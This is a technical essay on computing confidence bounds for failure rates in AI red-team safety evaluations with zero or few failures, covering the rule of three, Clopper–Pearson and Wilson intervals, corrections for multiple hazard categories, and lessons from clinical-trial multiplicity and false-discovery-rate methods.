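### Why the usual error bars fail at zero

The most common error bar for a percentage is based on the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent measurements tend to follow. If the observed failure rate over n prompts is f, its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of f. With no failures, f and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the test used three prompts or three million.

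The normal approximation is also badly wrong just above zero. One failure in 300 prompts gives an observed rate of 0.33% and an interval from −0.32% to 0.99%. The lower end is impossible, since a failure rate can't be negative. The upper end would let the category pass a 1% limit, but the exact method gives an upper bound of 1.57%, so the category should fail.

Statisticians have long known about these problems. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the interval's true reliability varies erratically with the failure rate and the sample size, and that common textbook advice on when to use it cannot be trusted. In medicine, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximations cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events, and that such studies often gave no interval.

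Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of language-model test results, with between 3 and 100 questions each, and checked how often various intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal-approximation interval contained it only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. They also warn against using the size of a whole benchmark to justify the approximation for each of its parts. In the running example, having 3,600 prompts overall does not make the error bars more accurate for a category with 300.

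They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Since a candidate above zero has a standard error above zero, the interval does not collapse. After a clean result, its upper end is

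z²/(n + z²),

where z is the number of standard errors allowed. For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96 and 300 clean prompts give 1.26%, slightly more than the exact 1.22%.

The one-sided version is less cautious. With z = 1.645, its bound for 300 clean prompts is 0.89%, compared with 0.99% by the exact method. A model with a true failure rate just above 0.89% would have a 6.8% chance of passing all 300 prompts, so the bound has less than the stated 95% confidence. This version would require only 268 clean prompts to meet the 1% limit, while the exact method requires 299.

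Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues find the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than it needs to be. Their reasons are sound if the aim is a short interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider because it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* plots the difference for counts of rare events. The chance that the exact interval misses the true value is always below 5%, while for an approximate interval of Wilson's type it can be above or below 5%.

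The simulations in the *Position* paper also provide little evidence about very safe models. When Bowyer and colleagues compared these intervals, they drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0% and 100%, so only about one simulated model in a hundred had a failure rate below 1%. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice for a safety limit, where the important error is accepting a model that is too dangerous.

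### What the bound takes for granted

An "exact" bound on a failure rate holds only under certain assumptions. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) lists several for a closely related problem, bounding how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags a human author. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 human documents without a false alarm. The documents must be independent of one another and of the data used to build the detector. Documents that share an author or descend from the same prompt may not be independent. The auditor must also fix the number of documents in advance, because stopping when the results look good requires a different method.

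The bound also assumes that the failure rate is constant across trials. Drawing each prompt at random from the attack population satisfies this assumption even if some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure, because every trial has the same chance of failure before its prompt is drawn. If evaluators use a fixed list of prompts and see no failures, the bound still holds for the average failure rate. For example, if half of 300 prompts fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.8%, compared with 4.9% if all of them fail 1% of the time.

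Changing the model during testing weakens the evidence more. If the developer updates the safeguards after 150 prompts without a failure, and the evaluators then run another 150 without a failure, only the second 150 are direct evidence about the updated model. They give an upper bound of 1.98% on its failure rate, twice the bound from 300 prompts.

Finally, the calculation assumes perfect grading, so the true rate may be above the bound if the grader overlooks some failures.

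### Why the bound is not an estimate

An upper bound depends on the amount of testing as well as on the model. If evaluators see no failures when they test a model on 50 prompts and then on 3,000, the bound falls from 5.8% to 0.1% although the model has not changed. A developer who reports bounds of 5.8% for defamation and 0.1% for self-harm after seeing no failures in either category has not shown that the model handles self-harm better. Eypasch and colleagues gave surgeons the same warning about small series.

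They also called the bound a good estimate of "the worst case that is compatible with the observed data". That is too strong, because in the running example a failure rate of 1.5% would still produce a clean result about 1% of the time.

Some critics consider the rule of three too pessimistic to be useful. Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that decision-makers also need an estimate of the most likely risk, which is usually much closer to zero. They propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when n trials produce no events, and using the observed rate otherwise. The formula approximates an earlier estimate that Quigley and Revie designed to minimize the largest expected error. For 300 prompts with no failures, it gives 0.13%, compared with the rule of three's upper bound of 1%.

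Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital that changes how it treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nationally, 1% of cases end in a preventable death. After the change, the hospital sees none in 50 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, so it cannot show an improvement on the national 1%. The proposed estimate is 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the new treatment reduced the risk.

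That conclusion is too generous, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The formula 2/(5n) drops below 1% as soon as n exceeds 40, so any run of 41 patients without a preventable death would count as an improvement. The formula may give a reasonable single estimate of a risk, but it does not show how well the data support that estimate. An evaluator who reported 0.13% for a hazard category without the upper bound would make a short test look like strong evidence of safety.

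The rule of three is meant to give an upper bound, not a best guess. Hanley's wording, which Eypasch and colleagues quote, is that the chance of the event is "at most three in n". Quigley and colleagues also object that the rule has no equally simple version for tests with failures, but the Poisson multipliers largely fill that gap. Their more serious objection is that pessimism builds up when people combine several bounds, as they do when they add up the bounds for twelve categories.

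Treating the bound as the true rate can mislead even for a single risk. The review for drug-safety specialists describes regulatory guidance that uses 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on the market. A side effect that never appeared in a small trial can then be listed as more common than it is.

The upper bound is not always the cautious choice either. *The First Positive* considers a medical test with no false positives in about 13,000 uses. If the false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the disease. If the rate is at its upper bound of 3/13,000, only 1.7% of them do, because the disease is very rare in the group tested. A doctor who used the upper bound to be safe would tell patients that a positive result was almost certainly wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback,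 2002) therefore advises against using upper bounds in later decisions and prefers a Bayesian calculation that uses the whole range of plausible rates.

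## Combining the categories into one statement

Evaluators can combine the twelve categories of the running example by claiming that every category's failure rate is below its own bound, that the worst category's failure rate is below the 1% limit, or that the average failure rate over the requests they expect is low.

The upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on how the categories are combined. From the same 3,600 prompts without a failure, common methods give a bound of 1.81% for every category, 0.99% for the worst category and 0.083% for an equally weighted average.

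### Correcting each bound

The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their individual chances. So if evaluators allow each of K bounds a 0.05/K chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. This method is called the Bonferroni correction. In the example, each of the 12 categories gets a bound with a 0.05/12, or about 0.42%, chance of being too low.

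For a clean result, the correction changes only one number. The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, and it becomes the logarithm of K/0.05. The exact bound for a category with n clean prompts is

1 − (0.05/K)^(1/n).

| Categories | Multiplier, ln(K/0.05) | Bonferroni bound, 300 clean prompts each | Šidák bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 12 | 5.5 | 1.81% | 1.80% |
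| 20 | 6.0 | 1.98% | 1.97% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 2.50% | 2.49% |

Because the multiplier grows with the logarithm of K, each extra category soon adds little to the bound. Going from 12 categories to 100 raises it only from 1.81% to 2.50%. But the increase from one category to 12 nearly doubles the bound, and the model in the example no longer meets its 1% limit. To meet it, the evaluators would need 546 clean prompts in each category instead of 299.

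The Šidák correction in the last column reverses the multiplication that produced the 46% joint error. It sets the error per category at 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%, so that the chance of all twelve bounds being correct is exactly 95%. Because it multiplies probabilities, it assumes that the results in different categories are independent. Bonferroni only adds the error probabilities, and it holds however the results are related. Šidák lowers the bound by just 0.01 percentage points here, which hardly justifies the extra assumption.

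Evaluators don't have to divide the 5% equally. They could allow the most important category, say chemical weapons, an error of 1% and share the remaining 4% equally among the other eleven. With 300 clean prompts in each category, the bound for chemical weapons falls to 1.52% and the others rise slightly, to 1.85%. Evaluators have to fix the division before testing, since otherwise they could give the largest share to whichever category turned out badly.

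The bounds are higher, but readers can pick any category after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this property to decide how uncertain a language model may be before it must decline to answer. The paper computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate at each of 101 possible thresholds, dividing the 5% among all of them. It can then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is low enough without invalidating the guarantee.

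K is the number of claims that must hold together, which may differ from the number of categories. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 prompts and the responses of two OpenAI models in four harm categories. Harmful sexual prompts led to harmful responses 24.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% in the other categories. They had planned to compare sexual content with each of the other three categories, so they gave each difference a 98.33% interval. All three intervals are above zero. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, divides its 5% error rate among 18 planned comparisons and leaves the unplanned ones uncorrected, labelling them exploratory.

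### Requiring every category to pass

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know that every category is below the limit, rather than the number for each one. The all-must-pass test is designed for this. Evaluators test each category at the ordinary 5% level and accept the model only if every category passes.

*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proposed the test for buyers of manufactured goods. Its example was upholstery fabric, for which an industry specification set standards of strength, shrinkage, colour fastness and fire resistance. Berger was surprised not to find such a simple method in the literature on testing or quality control.

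The proof is short. Suppose the model is unacceptable, so that at least one category has a failure rate of 1% or more. Choose one such category and call it j. The model cannot pass unless j passes, and j passes at most 5% of the time. Therefore

P(all categories pass) ≤ P(category j passes) ≤ 0.05.

The argument holds for any number of categories, whether or not they are independent, because the other eleven can only make an unacceptable model less likely to pass. Berger valued this for fabric because it removed the need for a realistic joint model of the measurements, some of which were counts, others continuous, and several probably correlated.

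He also showed that under mild conditions the joint error reaches the chosen level. The worst case is a product that just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the running example, a model with a 1% failure rate in one category and none elsewhere passes 4.9% of the time. If two categories have a 1% failure rate and their results are independent, the model passes 0.24% of the time.

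The test is also hard to improve on. Berger found a theorem in *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1952) that applies to it. Under Lehmann's conditions, among rules that never turn a pass into a fail when the measurements improve, none with the same 5% error gives acceptable products a better chance of passing. The theorem covers continuous measurements, so it is only a guide for counts of failures. The test is still strict. A model with a 0.1% failure rate in all twelve categories, a tenth of the limit, would get through all 3,600 independent prompts without a failure only 2.7% of the time.

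Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test. The set of unacceptable models is a union because it includes every model that is bad in any category, and the set of passing results is an intersection because a model must pass in every category. Purdue University's lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* still use upholstery fabric as the example when teaching the method.

By the same argument, the highest of the twelve ordinary 95% bounds is also a 95% bound on the worst category's failure rate. Whichever category is truly worst, its own bound is correct in at least 95% of tests, and the highest bound is at least as high. In the example, all twelve bounds are 0.99%, so the evaluators can state with 95% confidence that the worst category has a failure rate of at most 0.99%.

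Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, applies the rule to software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as adding an index to a database. The software approves the action only if the lower bound on its benefit is at least zero under every plausible causal model of the situation. If the correct model is one of those considered, the chance of approving a harmful action is no higher than with a single bound. Rovai notes that a Bonferroni correction would be needed if one favourable model were enough for approval. The experiments used only one causal model at a time, so they did not test the rule across several models.

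Other researchers correct for multiple checks where they may not need to. In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) edit the instructions that a language model follows when it grades student essays. They accept an edit only if it corrects enough errors and, at each boundary between scores, adds few new ones. They divide the permitted error equally among these checks. A scale from 1 to 6 has five boundaries, so there can be six checks. With a total permitted error of 5%, showing that an edit spoils less than 8% of the correct decisions at one boundary takes 58 decisions without a new error, compared with 36 if the permitted error is not divided. By Berger's proof, using the full 5% for each check would already keep the chance of accepting an unsuitable edit at 5%. Dividing it is useful only if readers also want to rely on the individual bounds.

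Some procedures need both rules. *CITE* (2026) certifies that one answer is the most probable when a language model is asked the same question repeatedly. The leading answer must be more probable than every other answer, which is an intersection-union requirement. But the certificate also depends on two other bounds, one of which covers answers that have not yet appeared. An error in any of the three parts could produce a false certificate, so each part gets a third of the permitted error probability.

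### Why this does not contradict Bonferroni

In the clean run, the evaluators can say that the worst category's rate is at most 0.99%, and therefore that all twelve rates are. Yet the Bonferroni bound for the same data is 1.81%, and when evaluators publish twelve uncorrected bounds of 0.99%, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 46%.

The explanation depends on what the evaluators would have published if the results had been different. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in every category. In 45% of tests, at least one category has no failures, while most of the others have several. An evaluator who publishes a separate bound for each category then reports 0.99% for any category with no failures, which is too low. An evaluator who applies the highest bound to every category uses the bound from the category with the most failures, which is well above 1%. That bound would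 be too low only if all twelve categories had no failures, which practically never happens.

After a clean run, both evaluators report the same twelve numbers. Only the evaluator who had planned to use the highest bound for every category can claim 95% joint confidence in them, because confidence is a property of the whole procedure.

The adjustment that *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* recommends for joint conclusions is for tests of an intersection null hypothesis. Here, that hypothesis would be that all twelve categories are at or above the limit, and a good result in any one of them would be enough to reject it. An all-must-pass test instead requires a good result in every category.

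The uncorrected rule limits what evaluators can claim when a category fails. If they see one failure in the fraud category, the model does not pass, and they cannot claim instead that the other eleven categories are below 0.99%, because they would be choosing those eleven for the reason that they had no failures. They can still say that every category, including fraud, is below the highest bound, which is now 1.57%. Even with one failure, this is lower than the Bonferroni bound of 1.81% for a category with no failures.

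Several failures in one category raise the highest bound much more. If the model fails on 10 of the 300 fraud prompts, the highest bound is 5.6%, and it applies even to categories with no failures. Bonferroni still gives each of those categories a bound of 1.81%, so it is better for a developer who expects one or two weak categories and wants to publish useful numbers for the rest.

### Counting failures over the whole run

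The total-count bound starts from the number of failures in all categories together. Let category k have n_k prompts and a failure rate of p_k. The expected number of failures in the whole run is the sum of n_k × p_k over all categories, written Σ n_k p_k. If the prompts are independent, the probability of a clean run is the product of the twelve separate probabilities, which can't exceed

e^(−Σ n_k p_k).

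This is below 5% whenever the expected number of failures is above 3.00. A clean run therefore gives, with 95% confidence,

Σ n_k p_k ≤ 3.00.

No term in the sum can be negative, so each term is also at most 3.00. Every category therefore satisfies p_k ≤ 3/n_k at the same time, with no Bonferroni correction. In the example, that bound is about 1% for each category, or 0.99% by the exact calculation.

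Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive the same inequality for software that must shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But only one hardware component was available for such tests, so Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how to bound a whole system's probability of failure from failure-free tests of its parts.

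If the run has any failures, the Poisson multiplier for the total count replaces the 3.00. This multiplier is 4.74 for one failure anywhere in the run and 6.30 for two. The table compares the resulting bounds when every category has 300 prompts.

| Result of the run | Highest uncorrected bound, for every category | Total-count bound, for every category | Bonferroni, clean categories | Bonferroni, categories with failures |
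|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1.81% | – |
| One failure | 1.57% | 1.57% | 1.81% | 2.52% |
| Two failures in different categories | 1.57% | 2.08% | 1.81% | 2.52% |
| Two failures in one category | 2.08% | 2.08% | 1.81% | 3.13% |

For clean categories, the Bonferroni bound is lower than the total-count bound once there are two or more failures. When every category has the same number of prompts, the total-count bound is never lower than the highest uncorrected bound. The total-count bound has advantages when the numbers differ, because each category's bound reflects its own testing. It is also useful when evaluators want to bound an average.

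The bounds on single categories do not require independence between categories. The total count is at least as high as the count in the category with the largest expected number of failures, so a bound based on the total is at least as cautious as one based on that category alone. For the same reason, evaluators can use the highest count in any one category instead of the total, which helps when failures are spread across categories. A statement about the sum of the rates does require independence, because it relies on multiplying the twelve probabilities.

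Evaluators have to choose the method before they see the results. If they compute both the Bonferroni and total-count bounds and publish whichever is lower, the two proofs together guarantee only that the joint error is at most 10%. The problem is worse if they plan to use the highest bound for all categories but switch to separate uncorrected bounds after a failure. For a model with a 1% failure rate in every category, that switch brings the joint error back to 45%.

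### What reliability engineers call a series system

A series system fails if any of its components fails. A safety test has the same structure if we imagine a round of twelve prompts, one from each category. The round is safe only if the model handles all twelve safely.

If failures in different categories are independent, the chance that a round contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_12). For small rates, this is close to the sum of the twelve rates. If the overlap between failures is unknown, the chance lies between the largest single rate and the sum. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives this range for losses that can arise by several pathways and recommends using the sum as the safe choice.

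In 1964, the Soviet researchers Mirnyi and Solovyev found that when no component fails a test, the bound for the whole system is the ordinary bound for the component with the fewest tests. Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov admit in *Statistical Reliability Engineering* that this looks paradoxical, and explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers assemble the tested components into complete systems. They can build only as many systems as they have of the scarcest component, and none of those systems would have failed. The leftover components give no further information about complete systems. In the example, the 3,600 prompts make up 300 complete rounds without a failure, so the bound on a round's failure rate is 0.99%.

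After a failure, the upper bound depends on which results count as better. In 1957 Buehler devised a general method while studying the product of two small failure probabilities. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) applies it to systems like this one. Before testing, the engineers rank every possible combination of failure counts from best to worst. After testing, they collect all the combinations that rank at least as high as the one they observed. The upper bound is the highest system failure rate at which a result from that collection would still have a 5% chance of occurring.

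No valid 95% bound that follows the same ranking as Buehler's is lower than Buehler's for any result. The total-count bound on the sum of the rates corresponds to ranking runs by their total number of failures. Harris and Soms instead rank runs by measures such as the estimated reliability of the whole system, and extend results that Alan Winterbottom proved for special cases in 1974. Every sensible ranking puts a run with no failures at the top, so these methods agree for that run.

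Even the lowest possible bound does not always behave sensibly. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples in which the estimated reliability of a system rises but the confidence interval gets longer.

### Averages over expected traffic

An evaluator might bound the sum of the twelve failure rates by adding the twelve separate bounds, which gives 11.9%, or an average of 0.99%. The total-count calculation gives a much lower bound. Since every category has 300 prompts, 300 times the sum of the rates is at most 3.00, so the sum is at most 1.0% and the average at most 0.083%.

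Quigley and colleagues object to this build-up of pessimism when people combine rule-of-three bounds. Adding the bounds allows for a model that fails at its worst plausible rate in all twelve categories at once. If the results are independent, a run with no failures almost rules out such a model. The total-count bound allows for about three expected failures in the whole run, wherever they occur, while the sum of separate bounds allows for about three in each category.

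The lower figure depends on independence between categories. Suppose testers write 300 jailbreak templates and use each in all twelve categories, and a template works either everywhere or nowhere. The 3,600 prompts then amount to only 300 trials, and an average failure rate of 0.99% is compatible with a clean run. Without independence, the bound on the worst category still bounds any average across categories, because an average is never higher than its largest term.

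Real requests are not spread evenly over the categories. If category k makes up a share w_k of the requests, the average failure rate per request is Σ w_k p_k. The highest value compatible with a clean run puts all three expected failures into the category where each prompt has to stand for the most traffic. The bound is therefore

3.00 × the largest value of w_k/n_k.

For example, if 40% of harmful requests are hateful and every category has 300 prompts, the bound is 3.00 × 0.40/300, or 0.40%, almost five times the figure for equal shares. Evaluators can bring it back to 0.083% by distributing the 3,600 prompts in proportion to traffic. Bishop and Povyakalo likewise find that, for some systems, a well-chosen distribution of component tests is as informative as testing the complete system.

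Testing in proportion to traffic gives the lowest average bound, but it leaves rare categories with few prompts. Hateful requests would get 1,440 prompts, and a weapons category with 1% of the traffic would get 36, so the upper bound for weapons would be 8.0%. A rare category may be the one where a single failure does the most harm.

Weights can also express severity. *On Confidence Limits for the Performance of a System* (Saunders, 1967) addresses how to judge a rocket such as the Saturn when its components almost never fail in tests. Some malfunctions would destroy the vehicle and others would only degrade its performance, so Saunders weighted each component's malfunction rate by the probability that a malfunction would cause the loss of the vehicle. Evaluators could weight hazard categories by expected harm in the same way, without changing the formula for the bound. They would have to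 defend the weights, though, and a disagreement about whether a weapons failure is ten or a thousand times worse than a defamation failure would change the result far more than any choice of statistical method.

### When one category has only 50 prompts

Suppose weapons prompts are expensive to write, so the evaluators have only 50 of them and 300 prompts in each of the other eleven categories. The model again has no failures. The run is only 7% smaller, but the bounds change unevenly.

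The weapons category has an upper bound of 5.8%, so the model fails the all-must-pass test. It could not have passed, because a category needs at least 299 clean prompts to meet the 1% limit and weapons had fewer. The highest uncorrected bound, also 5.8%, is valid for all categories but gives little information about the eleven that had more testing. The Bonferroni correction gives separate bounds of 1.81% for the eleven and 10.4% for weapons. The total-count method gives lower bounds for both, at 0.99% and 5.8%.

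The sum of the twelve rates is now at most 5.8%, compared with 1.0% before, because all three expected failures could be in the weapons category. The bound on the equally weighted average rises almost sixfold, to 0.48%. (Adding the separate bounds would give 17% for the sum.)

A traffic-weighted average may barely change. If weapons requests make up 1% of harmful requests and each of the other categories makes up 9%, the bound on the average is 3.00 × 0.09/300, or 0.09%. A developer could truthfully report a bound of less than one failure in 1,000 harmful requests even though the data were consistent with the model failing on more than one in twenty weapons requests.

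The ranking in Buehler's method starts to matter when a well-tested category, such as hate, has one failure. Ranking by the total count raises the bound on the failure rate of a round from 5.8% to 9.1%, as though the failure had happened among the 50 weapons prompts. With a ranking by estimated reliability, the result of Harris and Soms puts the bound between 5.8% and 6.4%. One failure in 300 gives an estimated rate of 0.33%, which corresponds to only a sixth of a failure in 50 rounds. Evaluators who expect to test some categories much less than others therefore have good reason to rank by estimated reliability, as long as they choose that ranking in advance.

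The table gives the bounds for a clean run, first with 300 prompts in every category and then with only 50 in one of them.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Method | Bound, 300 prompts in each category | Bound, one category with 50 | Independence between categories needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every category is below its own bound | Bonferroni | 1.81% | 1.81% for eleven, 10.4% for one | No |
| Every category is below its own bound | Šidák | 1.80% | 1.80% for eleven, 10.3% for one | Yes |
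| Every category is below its own bound | Total count | 0.99% | 0.99% for eleven, 5.8% for one | No |
| The worst category is below the bound | All-must-pass, or highest uncorrected bound | 0.99% | 5.8% | No |
| The sum of the twelve rates is below the bound | Total count | 1.0% | 5.8% | Yes |
| The equally weighted average is below the bound | Total count | 0.083% | 0.48% | Yes |
| The equally weighted average is below the bound | Average of the total-count category bounds | 0.99% | 1.4% | No |

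## How clinical trials treat many endpoints, and which rules carry over

The Bonferroni correction and the all-must-pass test give different bounds for the same twelve clean categories because they support different claims. A drug company faces a similar choice when a trial measures several endpoints. It has an incentive to choose after seeing the results, so regulators set written rules for that choice.

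The main European text is *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from EMA (then called EMEA). *Regulatory issues with multiplicity in drug approval* (2018) mentions a newer European draft, but EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still lists the revision as under way. In the United States, FDA lists its 2022 guidance as final.

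### One success or every success

In FDA's example, a trial of a burn drug can succeed on either of two endpoints, faster healing or less scarring. The company has two chances of a lucky result, so it must correct for them. A migraine drug can instead be required to succeed on every endpoint, relieving both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. This rule is stricter and needs no correction. FDA calls these co-primary endpoints.

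EMEA explains the difference by asking whether anyone has "an opportunity to choose the most favourable result". Without that choice, testing several endpoints cannot inflate the rate of false successes. The same question can be used to sort the claims a developer might make after red-teaming.

| Rule in a drug trial | Comparable claim about a model | Correction needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed on any one endpoint | The new model is safer than the old one in at least one category | Yes |
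| Succeed on every co-primary endpoint | Every category's failure rate is below 1% | No |
| Succeed on a composite endpoint, which pools several events | The failure rate over all prompts is below 1% | No, but single categories may be far worse |
| Report an exploratory endpoint | A category published for information only | No, because no conclusion rests on it |

Trials often use composite endpoints because serious events are rare, and pooling them gives more events to analyse. The pooled result can mislead when the events differ in severity. In a kidney trial that FDA describes, the composite was death, kidney failure or a doubling of a blood marker for kidney damage. The marker accounted for 52% of the first events and death for 29%. EMEA warns that a benefit on the milder events can mask harm on the more serious ones. It also objects to claims that describe a composite result by its most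 serious event. For example, if a trial of "death or liver transplantation" records few deaths, the company may not claim that its drug reduces mortality. By the same reasoning, a developer whose test has a low pooled failure rate but only 50 weapons prompts should not advertise that the model is safe "on weapons, fraud and hate".

Requiring success on every endpoint makes a trial harder to pass. If each of two independent endpoints has an 80% chance of showing a real effect, the chance that both do is 64%. With twelve such endpoints, the chance that all do is 7%. For the same reason, even a model at a tenth of the 1% limit in every category would rarely pass the test in the running example.

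FDA advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints. Safety evaluators can't follow that advice by dropping categories such as self-harm or weapons. FDA also rejects relaxing the permitted error on each endpoint from 5% to 6% or 7%, because this weakens the evidence on every endpoint. In the running example, a 7% error would reduce the requirement from 299 clean prompts to 265. A model with a 1% failure rate on weapons and none elsewhere would then pass 7% of the time.

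### Testing hazards in order of severity

Under an all-must-pass rule, a single failure in the defamation category can prevent a developer from claiming that its weapons failure rate is below 1%. A fixed-sequence test can still allow that claim. The evaluators order the categories before testing, then test each in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first that does not pass. They may claim that the failure rate is below the limit in every category that passed, but they may claim nothing about any later category, however good its results.

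No correction is needed, for much the same reason as in the all-must-pass test. The evaluators make a false claim when they pass a category whose true failure rate is at or above the limit. They can do so only if the first such category in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the evaluators in the running example rank the categories by severity, from weapons and child sexual exploitation to defamation. They see one failure, in the eighth category, nonviolent crime. They can claim with 95% joint confidence that the first seven are all below 1%. Bonferroni would not support that claim for any category, since its bound for a clean one is 1.81%. But the last four categories receive no claim, although all four were clean.

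FDA uses p-values to show how much a company can lose by testing endpoints in sequence. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the assumption under test were true, so a small p-value is evidence against that assumption. In FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The company cannot claim the second result because the sequence stopped at the first endpoint, although Bonferroni would have allowed the claim.

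Ordering the categories by severity is therefore not always best. If the evaluators put weapons first but have only 50 weapons prompts, the sequence stops there even if the model fails none of them, because 50 prompts are too few to show a failure rate below 1%. The evaluators then cannot make a claim about any of the other eleven categories, even with 3,300 prompts and no failures across them. They can either write more weapons prompts or put weapons last and acknowledge that they have not tested it well enough.

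Gatekeeping is a looser version that orders groups of endpoints instead of single ones. In a serial design, the evaluators could place the five categories of physical harm in the first group. If all five pass at the 5% level, the evaluators test the other seven with any method that keeps the joint error within that group at 5%. If any of the five fails, they make no claims about the other seven.

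For the second group they could use the Holm procedure, an improvement on Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on up to 0.05, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose each of the seven categories has 600 prompts, and six have no failures while one has a single failure. Against a 1% limit, the six have p-values of 0.0024 and the other has 0.017. Bonferroni passes only the six, because its threshold is 0.0071 for every category. Holm passes all seven, because the threshold for the last is 0.05. With 300 prompts each, none would pass by either method, because even a category with no failures has a p-value of 0.049, which is above 0.0071.

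FDA also describes parallel gatekeeping, where success on any one endpoint in the first group allows testing of the next group. This would work poorly for hazards ranked by severity, because a developer could fail on weapons, pass on self-harm and still make claims about defamation.

### Why regulators are wary of correcting for side effects

These rules mainly govern claims that a drug works. Side effects are more like red-team failures because a trial may record hundreds of types, most of them in only a few patients. Loke and colleagues point out that reviewers usually know a treatment's possible benefits beforehand but may not be able to list its harms. Trials are also unlikely to reveal rare harms.

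Suppose a trial gives a drug to 500 people and a placebo to another 500, and its investigators count 200 types of side effect. If all the cases of one type occur in the drug group, five cases are enough for statistical significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test without correction. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 types, twelve are needed. The corrected test would therefore miss the harm from a drug that had caused six heart attacks, against none on placebo.

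EMEA says that when analysts run many tests to flag possible risks, adjusting for the number of tests is "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It says a substantial difference in a serious side effect should cause concern whatever its p-value. The agency also treats unexpected benefits and harms differently. If a trial misses its main goal but deaths fall unexpectedly, the company needs further studies before it can claim the benefit. But if deaths rise, regulators may refuse the drug whether or not the company had planned to test mortality.

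The international guideline ICH E9 (1998), which FDA issues as its own guidance, is a little more open to corrections for multiple testing. It accepts them when analysts formally test for side effects, but adds that missing a real effect is usually the greater concern. For most trials it recommends describing the data and reporting confidence intervals, and it allows uncorrected p-values as "a flagging device" for differences worth a closer look. FDA's 2022 guidance applies its rules on multiple endpoints to safety outcomes only if the company has planned formal tests of them.

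Without correction, two hundred tests at the 5% level could produce up to ten false flags on average, though fewer when many types of side effect are too rare to reach significance. Someone has to investigate each flag, and a long list of doubtful side effects may distract doctors from the real ones.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false flag. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict rule that limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false flags among all flags raised. To keep this rate at or below 5%, an analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some forms of positive correlation.

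The procedure becomes more lenient as the number of real effects grows. With 40 types of side effect, the analyst needs a p-value below 0.00125 to flag one type on its own, the same threshold as Bonferroni. If ten types all have p-values below 0.0125, the analyst can flag all ten.

Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse adapted the method to side effects in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (2004). Their version has two levels because investigators usually sort side effects by body system, such as skin or digestion. The analyst uses the smallest p-value in each system to represent it, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure first across systems and then to the side effects within each system. The analyst flags a side effect only if it passes both steps.

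One of the vaccine trials they tried this on compared 148 toddlers who received a combined vaccine with 132 controls and recorded 40 types of event in eight body systems. Four types had p-values below 0.05: irritability (0.003), rash (0.021), diarrhoea (0.029) and a rash resembling measles or rubella (0.039). The one-level procedure at 5% flags none of them. The two-level procedure flags only irritability, because its body system has few other event types.

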